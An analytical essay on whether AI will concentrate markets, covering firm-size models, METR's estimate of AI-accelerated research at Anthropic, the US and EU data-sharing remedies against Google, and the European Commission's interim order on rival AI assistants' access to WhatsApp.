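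Now suppose AI turns the manager's knowledge into records that headquarters can own. If headquarters also owns the premises, it can run the café without her, and the forecasting system would add $80,000 to what it earns by doing so. Headquarters gains $90,000 from the system, so it invests. The manager stops investing her effort, but the system is worth $40,000 after costs and her effort was worth only $20,000, so central ownership is now more profitable. With different numbers, the manager could still be the better owner.

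Headquarters must also be able to use the knowledge it collects. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that it can handle knowledge from only a limited number of local businesses. They predict that as AI raises that number, more of these businesses will come under central control, leading to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

The early evidence for these predictions is weak. In their conference slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) cite rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities, and the spread of franchising. But US retail was already concentrating in the 1980s, so these trends may have little to do with AI. They also quote a founder of Gamma, an AI start-up, whose product manager built an analytics system himself instead of asking a data team. That could equally mean that a small firm no longer needs a data team.

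### How much difference the limits make

The American economist Robert Lucas published a model in 1978 that relates firms' sizes to the limits on management. A firm's output depends on how productive its management is, *z*, and how many workers it has, *n*:

output = *z* × *n*^*g*

The exponent *g* is less than 1 because the management has to spread its attention over more workers as the firm grows. If *g* is 0.8, doubling the workforce raises output by 74%. If *g* is 0.99, it raises output by almost 99%. A firm hires until one more worker would add less than the wage, *w* (measured in units of output), so:

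*n* = (*g* × *z* / *w*)^(1/(1 − *g*))

Dividing one firm's size by another's gives:

size ratio = (productivity ratio)^(1/(1 − *g*))

The table applies this to an industry of ten firms in which one is 10% more productive than the other nine.

| *g* | Leader's size relative to each rival | Leader's market share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 15% | 1,030 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 43% | 2,190 |
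| 0.99 | About 13,800 | 99.9% | 9,990 |

The same small advantage is barely noticeable at 0.8 and produces something very close to a monopoly at 0.99.

The wage cancels out of the ratio because every firm pays it. If AI makes labour half as expensive, all ten firms expand by the same multiple and their shares stay the same. Cheaper labour could even bring in more firms. In Lucas's model, people start a firm if they expect to earn more from it than from a job, and a lower wage makes jobs less attractive and staff cheaper. The minimum productivity needed to earn more as an owner than as an employee is proportional to the wage, so it halves if the wage halves and the price of output doesn't change.

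The exponent *g* is below 1 because management is scarce. If a firm could double its managers along with its workers, its output would nearly double and *g* would approach 1. The case for extreme concentration therefore depends on AI that can manage, not just do the work of junior staff very cheaply.

### Limits that would remain

A value of *g* close to 1 magnifies differences between firms, but AI may also make firms more alike. If rivals can rent the same AI workers and managers, the leader's advantage might shrink from 10% to 1%. Even with *g* at 0.95, the leader would be only 1.2 times as large as each rival, compared with 1.6 times in the first row of the table. The leader's advantage depends largely on whether it has something that others can't rent, such as private data or a better model.

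Copies also cost money to run. A firm that doubles its AI workers needs roughly twice as much compute, so apart from bulk discounts, its cost per worker doesn't fall as it grows. Expanding quickly may be more expensive, as Anthropic found when it had to buy compute on short contracts.

AI workers may not coordinate as well as Patel expects, either. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson mention emerging evidence that single AI agents do better than complicated multi-agent systems. They use it to question whether AI will strengthen local decision-makers, but it is equally a problem for a company made of a million copies. If agents interfere with one another, an automated firm has a span-of-control limit too.

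Demand is probably a stronger limit in most industries. Lucas's firms sell identical goods and can sell any amount at the going price. If customers see the firms' products as different, a growing firm has to cut its price to attract people who would rather buy elsewhere. With a constant price elasticity of demand, *ε*, and no limit on management at all (*g* = 1), the size ratio is:

size ratio = (productivity ratio)^(*ε* − 1)

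The average-sized firm in the San Francisco Fed researchers' model faces a demand elasticity of about 7.2. At that value, a firm with a 10% advantage grows to 1.8 times the size of its rival, even though it can copy managers freely. With nearly identical products and an elasticity of 50, it grows to about 107 times the size. Automated firms would therefore tend to take over markets for standardised goods and services much more completely than markets where tastes differ.

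A hotel company can copy its AI booking agent, but some inputs, such as its beach, can't be copied. A law firm or hospital needs licensed people in many places, and Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept that licensing and antitrust could stop large AI-powered firms from forming. Customers may also take years to trust a new company with their savings or health, however well it runs.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that AI could instead move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters often has knowledge about marketing and supply chains that is hard to write down, while local managers follow a manual. A local owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as the chain does, and might no longer need it. Platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools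 for payments and logistics while leaving business decisions to them.

This depends on AI being widely available. Goldfarb notes that 40% of US adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that it spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. He sees no specific reason why more powerful AI should be different. Open-weight models and competition between developers would both help keep it available.

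Some evidence suggests that very small teams can now do more. Goldfarb cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. In the Danish data, small firms that adopted AI hired fewer people. But neither result shows that more people are starting businesses, or that these new businesses take sales from large companies.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig could be right about one measure of firm size and Goldfarb about another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a billion-dollar company with one employee. In a small market, such a firm could make most of the sales and still be the smallest employer in its industry.

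### AI developers as an early case

Renting AI workers does little to equalise firms if the owner of the best ones keeps them for itself. AI developers can do this, because they use new models in their own research before releasing them. They are also the most likely to automate their own work first, so they offer an early test of Patel's argument.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't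 explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public estimate uses an index of benchmark scores, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

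Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its claim that the redacted evidence supports the estimate deserves some weight. But the published figures alone are consistent with a much smaller acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling progress would take much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total without faster growth in compute. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour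 and experimental compute matter equally, then:

research speed ∝ √(labour × compute)

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to roughly ten times because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff have informally put the gain at about 12 times. But the result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 2.6 times as much labour before any allowance for harder discoveries.

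Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a speed-up by hiring any number of people. If she is right, AI has already got a company past one of the ordinary limits on growth. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction. In terms of Lucas's model, Anthropic has gained a lot of cheap, fast labour but cannot yet copy its managers.

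That could change quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the gains compound. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress. On 10 November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

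### Whether a research lead grows

Faster research concentrates the market only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace, and then doubles its speed while its rival stays at the old pace. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months of progress and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows from 6 months to 18.

| When the rival doubles its speed | Gap after one year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
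| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 18 months | 18 months |
| After six months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Immediately | 6 months | 3 months |

If both speed up immediately, the gap in ability doesn't widen, and the rival can cover it in half the time.

The middle row shows what happens if a developer's speed depends only on the AI it has built itself. The rival needs six months to reach the leader's starting level, then doubles its speed. From then on it does everything the leader does, six months later. But if research keeps accelerating, the difference in ability grows even though the delay stays the same. At four times the old pace, a six-month delay equals two years of progress at the old pace.

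Distillation, published research and staff who change jobs all help a follower catch up. A follower can also rent the leader's released models for its own research, though this helps less if the leader holds back its best ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. But a developer that withholds a model for long gives up sales it needs to pay for compute.

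METR studied only one company, so its assessment can't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers doesn't settle this either. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If all the leading developers use AI in much the same way, they may be speeding up together, and the main losers would be companies that can't afford enough compute to keep pace.

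Competition law does little to stop a firm from extending its lead through research, because research involves neither a merger nor exclusionary conduct. An authority might object if an AI developer refused to sell its best model to competitors, but the developer's lead could become very large before the case ended.

### From market dominance to political power

Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any job, the market for AI models would in effect be the whole economy. Whoever controlled the leading systems would then have unprecedented power, well beyond the power to raise prices. They call this scenario speculative but think governments should prepare for it. They see competition policy as a way to check political power as well as protect customers.

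Hitzig and Brynjolfsson list several ways economic power could become political power. Large firms can lobby governments and influence what people read and watch. Unions would lose bargaining power, since a strike doesn't hurt an employer that can run without its staff. People would also have less reason to invest in their education if AI made their skills less valuable, and Hitzig and Brynjolfsson worry that democracy would suffer without an educated public.

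Competition policy could help with only some of these problems. Rival developers might lobby against one another or offer the public different sources of information, although they could also lobby together for rules that suit them all. But strikes would be as ineffective against ten AI-staffed companies as against one, and competition between developers would not make education more worthwhile.

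Goldfarb doubts that the café model can support sweeping conclusions about political systems. He also warns that spreading powerful AI widely would make cyberattacks and advanced weapons easier to develop. A government worried about those dangers might prefer a few developers it can watch closely, even if that gives those companies more influence over it.

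## Google Search: data as an advantage and orders to share it

Regulators have much more experience of data advantages in web search than in AI. Search engines use records of what people type and click to improve their results, and better results attract more users, who generate more data. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by keeping rivals short of this data. He and the European Commission have since ordered Google to share some of it, and AI companies can be eligible to receive it.

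### How clicks improve search results

If most people who search for "jaguar speed" skip a page about cars and click one about the animal, the search engine can rank the animal page first next time. It can also learn from how long people hover over a result and how quickly they come back from a page. Rare searches are harder to learn from. Perhaps a dozen people a year look up the part number of an old dishwasher, and a small search engine may never receive that query.

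Google handled 89.2% of US searches in 2020, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. That is more than eight times as many as all other general search engines combined.

The value of extra data falls quickly, though, because the first few clicks show which page people want and later ones mostly confirm it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured this with internal records from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They followed new queries and tracked the click-through rate, a standard measure of how relevant the results are. Click-through rates can change for other reasons, so they counted only changes that came from a different page reaching the top. For a query that people have already searched for *n* times, their estimates give:

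click-through rate = 18.11% + 0.56% × (*n*^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

This is close to a logarithm, so each doubling of *n* adds a similar amount.

| Searches so far | Predicted click-through rate | Average gain per extra search since the previous row, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.1% | – |
| 10 | 19.5% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 21.0% | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 22.8% | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 24.8% | 0.0002 |

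One more search for a rare query is therefore worth several hundred times as much as one more search for a common query. But Google has an advantage on common queries too. If it has eight times as many searches as a rival for every query, the formula gives it a lead of 1.4 points when the rival has 10 searches for a query and 2 points when the rival has 10,000. The second figure is less reliable, because few new queries become that popular.

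Two earlier studies found effects broadly similar to those estimated by Allcott and colleagues. A study by He and colleagues found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 points, while Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, while Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply 6.1. Allcott and colleagues predict that Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had all of Google's data.

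### The 2024 findings on scale and defaults

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Google had paid Apple, Mozilla, Android phone makers and mobile carriers about $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. Mehta treated these agreements as exclusive in practice and found that they closed off about half of the market, measured by number of searches.

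The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts Mehta's findings that the agreements let Google see far more queries than any rival. The extra data improved its results, which brought in more users and more advertising revenue, and Google could spend that revenue on the next round of default payments. He also found that partners usually renewed without seriously considering another search engine.

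Google already had about 80% of US searches in 2009, before the conduct at issue, and Mehta accepted that it had the best search engine. Microsoft once offered Apple all of Bing's advertising revenue from Safari, Apple's browser, and Apple still expected to earn less than it did from Google.

For example, suppose Google earns $10 from a group of iPhone users and gives Apple 40%, or $4. Bing earns less per search and would make only $6 from the same people. If Apple made Bing the default and half of them went back to Google, Bing would make $3. Even if Bing gave Apple all of that, Apple would receive less than the $4 it gets from Google. Google regards this as proof that it won on quality. But Bing earns less partly because it has fewer users and advertisers, so the same facts also fit Mehta's account of a monopoly that reinforces itself.

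### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to find out why people use Google. They recruited 2,354 desktop users through an online survey panel and recorded their searches with a browser extension. 96% of the users did most of their searches on Google.

The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing, while 14% of the Bing users chose Google. This suggests that the effort of changing a setting keeps very few people on Google.

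They offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%, $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 raised it to 74%. After the two weeks, people in the $10 group chose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Many people had apparently underrated Bing because they had never used it.

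A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back afterward. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of those, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

The experiment also tested how much people care about the quality of results. Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid to use it, putting the most relevant last. Users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be anything from zero to about 9 points.

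They then used these results in a model of the US desktop market, in which Google starts with 89% and Bing has the rest.

| Policy | Change in Google's share, in percentage points | Change in consumers' benefit, per user per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 0.0 | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | −1.3 | +$0.07 |
| Chrome users get Bing for two weeks, then choose | −15 | +$0.06 |
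| Bing becomes the permanent default on Chrome | −39 | −$73 |

Data sharing does so little because Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly, and few people would switch to Bing in response. For the same reasons, the data feedback loop adds only about 1% to the effect of the other policies on market shares. On these estimates, search data gives the leader an advantage, but one far too small to tip the market by itself.

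The model compares Google with Bing, which already has a lot of data. A new search engine could gain more from additional data, since going from 10 searches to 10,000 raises the predicted click-through rate by 5.3 points. The experiment lasted only a few months, and a search engine's reputation may take years to catch up with its quality. It covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. Allcott and colleagues call their estimates of the value of data more speculative than their other findings. Three of the five have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

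### How far this applies to AI models

A search engine generates click records only when people use it, but developers train language models mostly on text, much of which any developer can collect from public websites, buy or generate with another model. xAI caught up with the leaders quickly, which it could hardly have done if a developer needed years of conversations with users.

AI developers collect data similar to search clicks, such as records of when chatbot users rephrase a question, complain or give up. But a model can apply what it learns from one question to thousands of others worded differently, so it matters less than it does for a search engine whether anyone has asked that exact question before. User data could become more important as AI does longer tasks, because a coding tool, for instance, can record whether its changes worked.

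The search evidence applies much more directly to chatbots that look things up on the web. These chatbots need an index of web pages and a way to rank them, which their developers must either build or rent. Google's lead in search could therefore become a lead in AI, which is the main reason Mehta included AI companies in the remedies.

### What Google must share in the United States

Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025, and the *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) turned them into detailed orders that December. Most took effect on 3 February 2026, and they last six years.

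Google must give qualified competitors a list of the web addresses in its search index. The list marks duplicates and gives each page's spam score, the type of device it suits, and when Google first saw and last visited it. It doesn't include the pages themselves or Google's ranking of them. Competitors still have to visit and store the pages, but they can avoid wasting money on spam and duplicates.

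Google must also share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, at least twice. It can keep its algorithms and trained models secret. Rivals pay marginal cost for both kinds of data, so they don't contribute to what Google spent collecting it. Mehta refused to include advertising data because the government hadn't shown how sharing it would increase competition.

To qualify, a company needs a credible plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or with companies that sell either. It must also meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and reapply every year. Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to easily meet this last requirement. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a committee of five technical experts.

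These companies will need time to use the better data, so Google must also sell them its search results under five-year licences, a practice called syndication. In the first year, a company can buy results for up to 40% of its US queries, and the limit then falls. The company chooses which queries to send to Google, so it could answer common ones itself and buy results for rare ones, where its own data is thinnest. Google doesn't have to sell at marginal cost, because Mehta worried that very cheap results would drive out other suppliers. But it must match the best terms it gives anyone else.

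Competitors may not train language models on the results they buy. The rules for the shared data are looser, and a company can use it to improve its algorithms and products as long as it does so to compete in search, search advertising or AI products that answer questions. Another restriction could matter more for AI companies. Google has to supply results only for queries from human users, not for "synthetic queries", which the judgment does not define. A chatbot often writes several searches of its own to answer one question, so Google and its competitors could easily disagree about which of these searches are synthetic.

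### Default contracts, AI products and Chrome

Google can still pay to be the default search engine, but each contract must end within a year. It can't make payment for one device or browser mode depend on what a partner does with another, so Apple could sell Google the default in Safari's normal mode and sell the default in private browsing to another company. Google also can't withhold its app store or any other app from a phone maker that refuses to install Google Search.

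The same limits cover Google's AI products if one of their main functions is to answer questions on a wide range of topics. They apply to the Gemini chatbot but not to the AI features in Google Photos. Google wanted looser rules that would have let it license Google Maps only to companies that also distributed Gemini. Mehta refused because, under those rules, Google could have repeated in AI what it had done in search.

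The government had asked for much more, including the sale of Chrome, Google's browser, and a complete ban on default payments. Mehta rejected a sale because Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, he allowed payments because he thought a ban could harm small browser developers that depend on the money, reduce partners' investment and make phones more expensive.

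Annual contracts help only if a rival can outbid Google. In the iPhone example, Bing would lose the auction every year. A chatbot company might do better than Bing if it expected to earn more from each user or to lose fewer of them to Google. This gives Mehta's remedy a better chance than it would have had in 2020, but its success depends largely on companies that weren't part of the original case.

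Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that a sale of Chrome wouldn't necessarily have helped either. If the new owner had sold the default back to Google, very little would have changed. If Bing had won it, Google's share would have fallen sharply, but many people would have ended up using a search engine they liked less. The judgment did not include the policy that did best in their model, a trial period followed by a choice.

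### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Google argues that the agreements were ordinary competition, because Apple and Mozilla chose the best product and users could easily switch. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in its Firefox browser in 2014 and returned to Google after users complained and searches declined. Google also says Mehta used the wrong legal test. He asked whether the agreements could reasonably have helped to maintain the monopoly. Google says a judge must first decide that they were exclusionary, because a better product also helps a company stay dominant.

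Google says slightly over half of US queries reach search engines through routes that nobody challenged, 28% through Safari and Firefox, and 19% through the disputed Android agreements. If the appeals court accepted the browser agreements as lawful, the rest of the case would cover less than a fifth of searches. The evidence on how strong defaults are is mixed. Most users in the Firefox episode cared enough to complain or leave, but many people in the experiment never switched back.

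Google objects that Mehta ordered remedies without working out how much of its position came from the illegal agreements and how much from having a better search engine. This objection seems serious, because an advantage gained illegally justifies data sharing much better than one gained through quality. Mehta relied on the rule that courts resolve doubts about a remedy against a company that has broken the law. Google also objects to helping AI companies, since chatbots didn't exist when it signed the agreements and nobody says it monopolises chatbots.

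The government wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling that lets Google pay to be the default search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). It also wants the court to order Google to sell Chrome. The states argue that unless the court bans these payments, Google can use its monopoly profits to buy the next round of defaults, Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports.

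Mehta turned down Google's request to suspend data sharing and syndication during the appeal. He called the request premature because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualified competitors were far from settled. The two sides were still arguing about the details in autumn 2026, when Google accused the government of going beyond the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

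The government and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. News reports up to early December gave no confirmed date.

### The European order

The European Union reached a similar remedy without a monopolization case. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. The Commission judged its first offer ineffective and issued a binding decision on 16 July 2026, described in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). (A separate decision that day covered rival AI assistants' access to Android features.)

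Providers of chatbots with search functions can receive the data under the European order, as they can in the United States if they qualify. The European order seems broader. Google must share, in anonymised form, the same data it collects to improve its own search services, whereas the US order covers the data behind two named systems. The European decision sets a formula for the price, which the Commission describes as fair, while the US price is marginal cost. A high price would matter most to small companies, which have fewer searches to spread it over.

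The privacy rules may matter more than the price. A search that thousands of people make reveals little about any of them, but a search for someone's name and an illness can identify a person even without an account name. The simplest protection is to remove queries that only a few people have typed. But if Google removed every query with fewer than 30 users, for example, rivals would lose the rare queries for which extra data is most valuable.

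The Commission developed a method with several layers of anonymisation, with help from outside privacy experts, and can revise it later. Google may also check whether giving data to a particular company would create serious security or privacy risks. This safeguard is reasonable, but it gives Google some influence over which rivals receive the data. In the United States, the government and the technical committee choose the safeguards.

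Google must start sharing data under the new terms in January 2027, almost three years after the duty took effect. It can challenge the decision in the EU courts. Under the Act, the Commission did not have to prove an abuse, but it still had to go through a long argument about what counts as useful data.

There is more evidence on an earlier European remedy. After its 2018 decision against Google, the Commission had Android users choose a search engine from a list. A study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found that this had little effect on market shares. A likely reason, based on an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, is that most people who have never tried another search engine choose Google. Better data could improve the alternatives, but people would still need a reason to try them.

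### What Gemini's rise shows

Gemini's share of consumer chatbot use rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30% by August 2026, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026). The app had 950 million monthly users, compared with 1 billion for ChatGPT. The group, which campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement, argues that Google is using its search profits and default payments to take over AI. It notes that Google pays Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on Samsung's phones. Apple also agreed in January 2026 to use Gemini in Siri for a reported $1 billion, while Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year for search.

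Google's appeal cites Mehta's description of AI as highly competitive and a finding that OpenAI reported a share of about 85%. On this view, a company that challenges a strong leader makes the market more competitive. If all of Gemini's 23-point gain had come from ChatGPT, their combined contribution to the HHI would have fallen from about 7,270 to 4,740. The shares may come from different measures, but concentration among chatbots has probably fallen.

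Both arguments can be partly right because they concern different markets. Gemini can reduce concentration among chatbots while helping Google keep its position in the broader market for answering questions. AI weakens Google's search monopoly if people move from Google Search to ChatGPT, but not if they move to Gemini.

Gemini's rise is weak evidence about whether the remedies work, because much of it happened before they took effect in February 2026 and Google hadn't yet had to hand over the user data. The campaign group also points out that Google's share of US search showed no sign of falling in the first six months, but Allcott and colleagues' results suggest there would be very little change so soon.

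A better test would be to see where Gemini's new users come from. If most of them arrive through defaults that Google pays for, and would choose another chatbot after trying both, the case for banning those payments is much stronger. If they seek Gemini out, its growth is more likely due to the quality of the product. Google's models were popular with the software developers in Demirer and colleagues' data, who don't choose models through phone defaults. So quality probably explains some of Gemini's success, though consumers may choose differently.

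### Slow cases and refused break-ups

The Google search case began in October 2020 and took more than five years to reach a final judgment. ChatGPT was released during that time, and Judge Mehta was able to extend the remedies to AI, but such a long delay can also cause a case to fail.

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. By then Facebook and Instagram were competing with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The FTC had to show monopoly power in the present, so it would have lost even if the purchases had harmed competition for years. It has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked the court not to revive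 the case.

The government's second case against Google concerned the technology that sells advertising space on websites. Google runs both an exchange, where advertisers bid for space, and the leading software that websites use to manage their space. A court in Virginia ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised these markets, and the government asked for a break-up. This would have been a vertical split, separating the exchange from the software, so each could have kept its scale.

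In September 2026 the judge refused to break up Google's ad tech business and ordered changes in conduct instead. She said the decision was "not a close call", according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google's exchange must send bids to rival websites' software in real time and that both of Google's products must work with Prebid, an open-source alternative. Google must also share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. The government has not ruled out an appeal, and website publishers are opposing Google's attempt to delay a related trial in New York.

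US enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. They did win on liability in both Google cases, and the courts ordered data sharing and interoperability. But such orders come years after the conduct. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so the market could change several times before a court rules.

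## WhatsApp and Android: orders to admit rival AI assistants

European regulators tried to move faster in the summer of 2026. On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants free access to WhatsApp while it investigated whether shutting them out was illegal. On 16 July the Commission told Google which parts of its phone operating system, Android, it must open to other companies' AI.

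Anyone can install an AI assistant as an ordinary app, but the company that controls the phone's operating system decides what the app can do. Suppose a driver wants to text a friend that she will be late. If she can open Gemini by voice and have it send the text, she will probably use it, even if she prefers another assistant that she would have to open by hand and that can't send texts. Over time, Gemini may also learn more about her habits than the assistant she prefers. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, so Google's decisions affect many people.

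WhatsApp matters because many people already have it open for much of the day and can write to an assistant there as they would to a friend, without installing anything. This especially helps a start-up that can't afford to advertise its own app.

### From a ban to a fee

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to communicate with another. A shop might use it to confirm orders. AI companies used the same interface to offer assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia.

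On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant, but a business such as an airline could still use a chatbot to answer its customers. The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft were among the companies that withdrew their chatbots, as Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* reports. That left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp.

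Italy's competition authority acted in November 2025, and the Commission opened its investigation on 4 December. On 9 February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order access while the investigation continued. Meta responded on 4 March by offering access for a fee. The table shows the terms in most of the European Union and draws partly on Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

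| Dates | Terms for rival assistants |
| --- | --- |
| Before 15 October 2025 | Free access |
| 15 October 2025 to 14 January 2026 | Closed to new providers |
| 15 January to 10 March 2026 | Closed to all |
| 11 March to 12 May 2026 | Open for a fee per message |
| From 13 May 2026 | Free access, which the Commission's order has required since June |

Meta charged between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country, according to Dataconomy. An assistant that split its answer into three messages had to pay three times. Suppose a start-up sends each user 100 messages a month, earns €2 per user, and spends €1 per user on running its model. Without the fee, it would make €1 per user. At Meta's lowest rate, it would owe €4.90 in fees and lose €3.90 per user, and at the highest rate it would lose €12.23.

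In April the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee was equivalent to the ban (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, later called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", but according to Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, she gave no details. The example suggests that she was right about free assistants with active users, though a company whose customers paid a lot and asked few questions might have been able to afford the fee. Meta AI had an advantage in either case, because any fee it paid would have gone to Meta.

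In May Meta offered rivals a month of free access to WhatsApp, according to Hancock (2026) in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Rivals therefore already had free access when the Commission announced that it was restoring that access. In practice, the order stopped Meta from charging them again when the month ended.

### The test for interim measures

Interim measures are temporary orders that apply until the Commission decides a case. To impose them under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission must show that a company appears "at first sight" to have broken competition law and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission has rarely used this power because the burden of proof is fairly high, according to the law firm Steptoe.

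The European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta because it found that Meta appeared to have dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It also found that Meta appeared to have abused this position by refusing access to a system it had built for other companies and had previously let them use.

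Meta had once allowed access, which matters because a dominant firm can generally refuse a competitor's first request unless the competitor can't do without the access. Steptoe explains that the Commission can establish an abuse more easily when a firm withdraws access it has already granted. This rule protects companies that have built a business on a platform's promise, but it also gives other platforms a reason never to open their systems, since they may be unable to close them again.

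The Commission argued that it had to act quickly because small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants, but perhaps not for much longer. Ribera warned that the market could tip before the investigation ended (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

This is probably the most debatable part of the case. Network effects are weak for AI assistants, so the market seems less likely to tip toward one firm than messaging was. Gemini's rapid rise also suggests that a late challenger can catch up. But Gemini had Google's money and phones behind it. A start-up without that support could go bankrupt during the investigation, and a Commission win would then come too late to help it.

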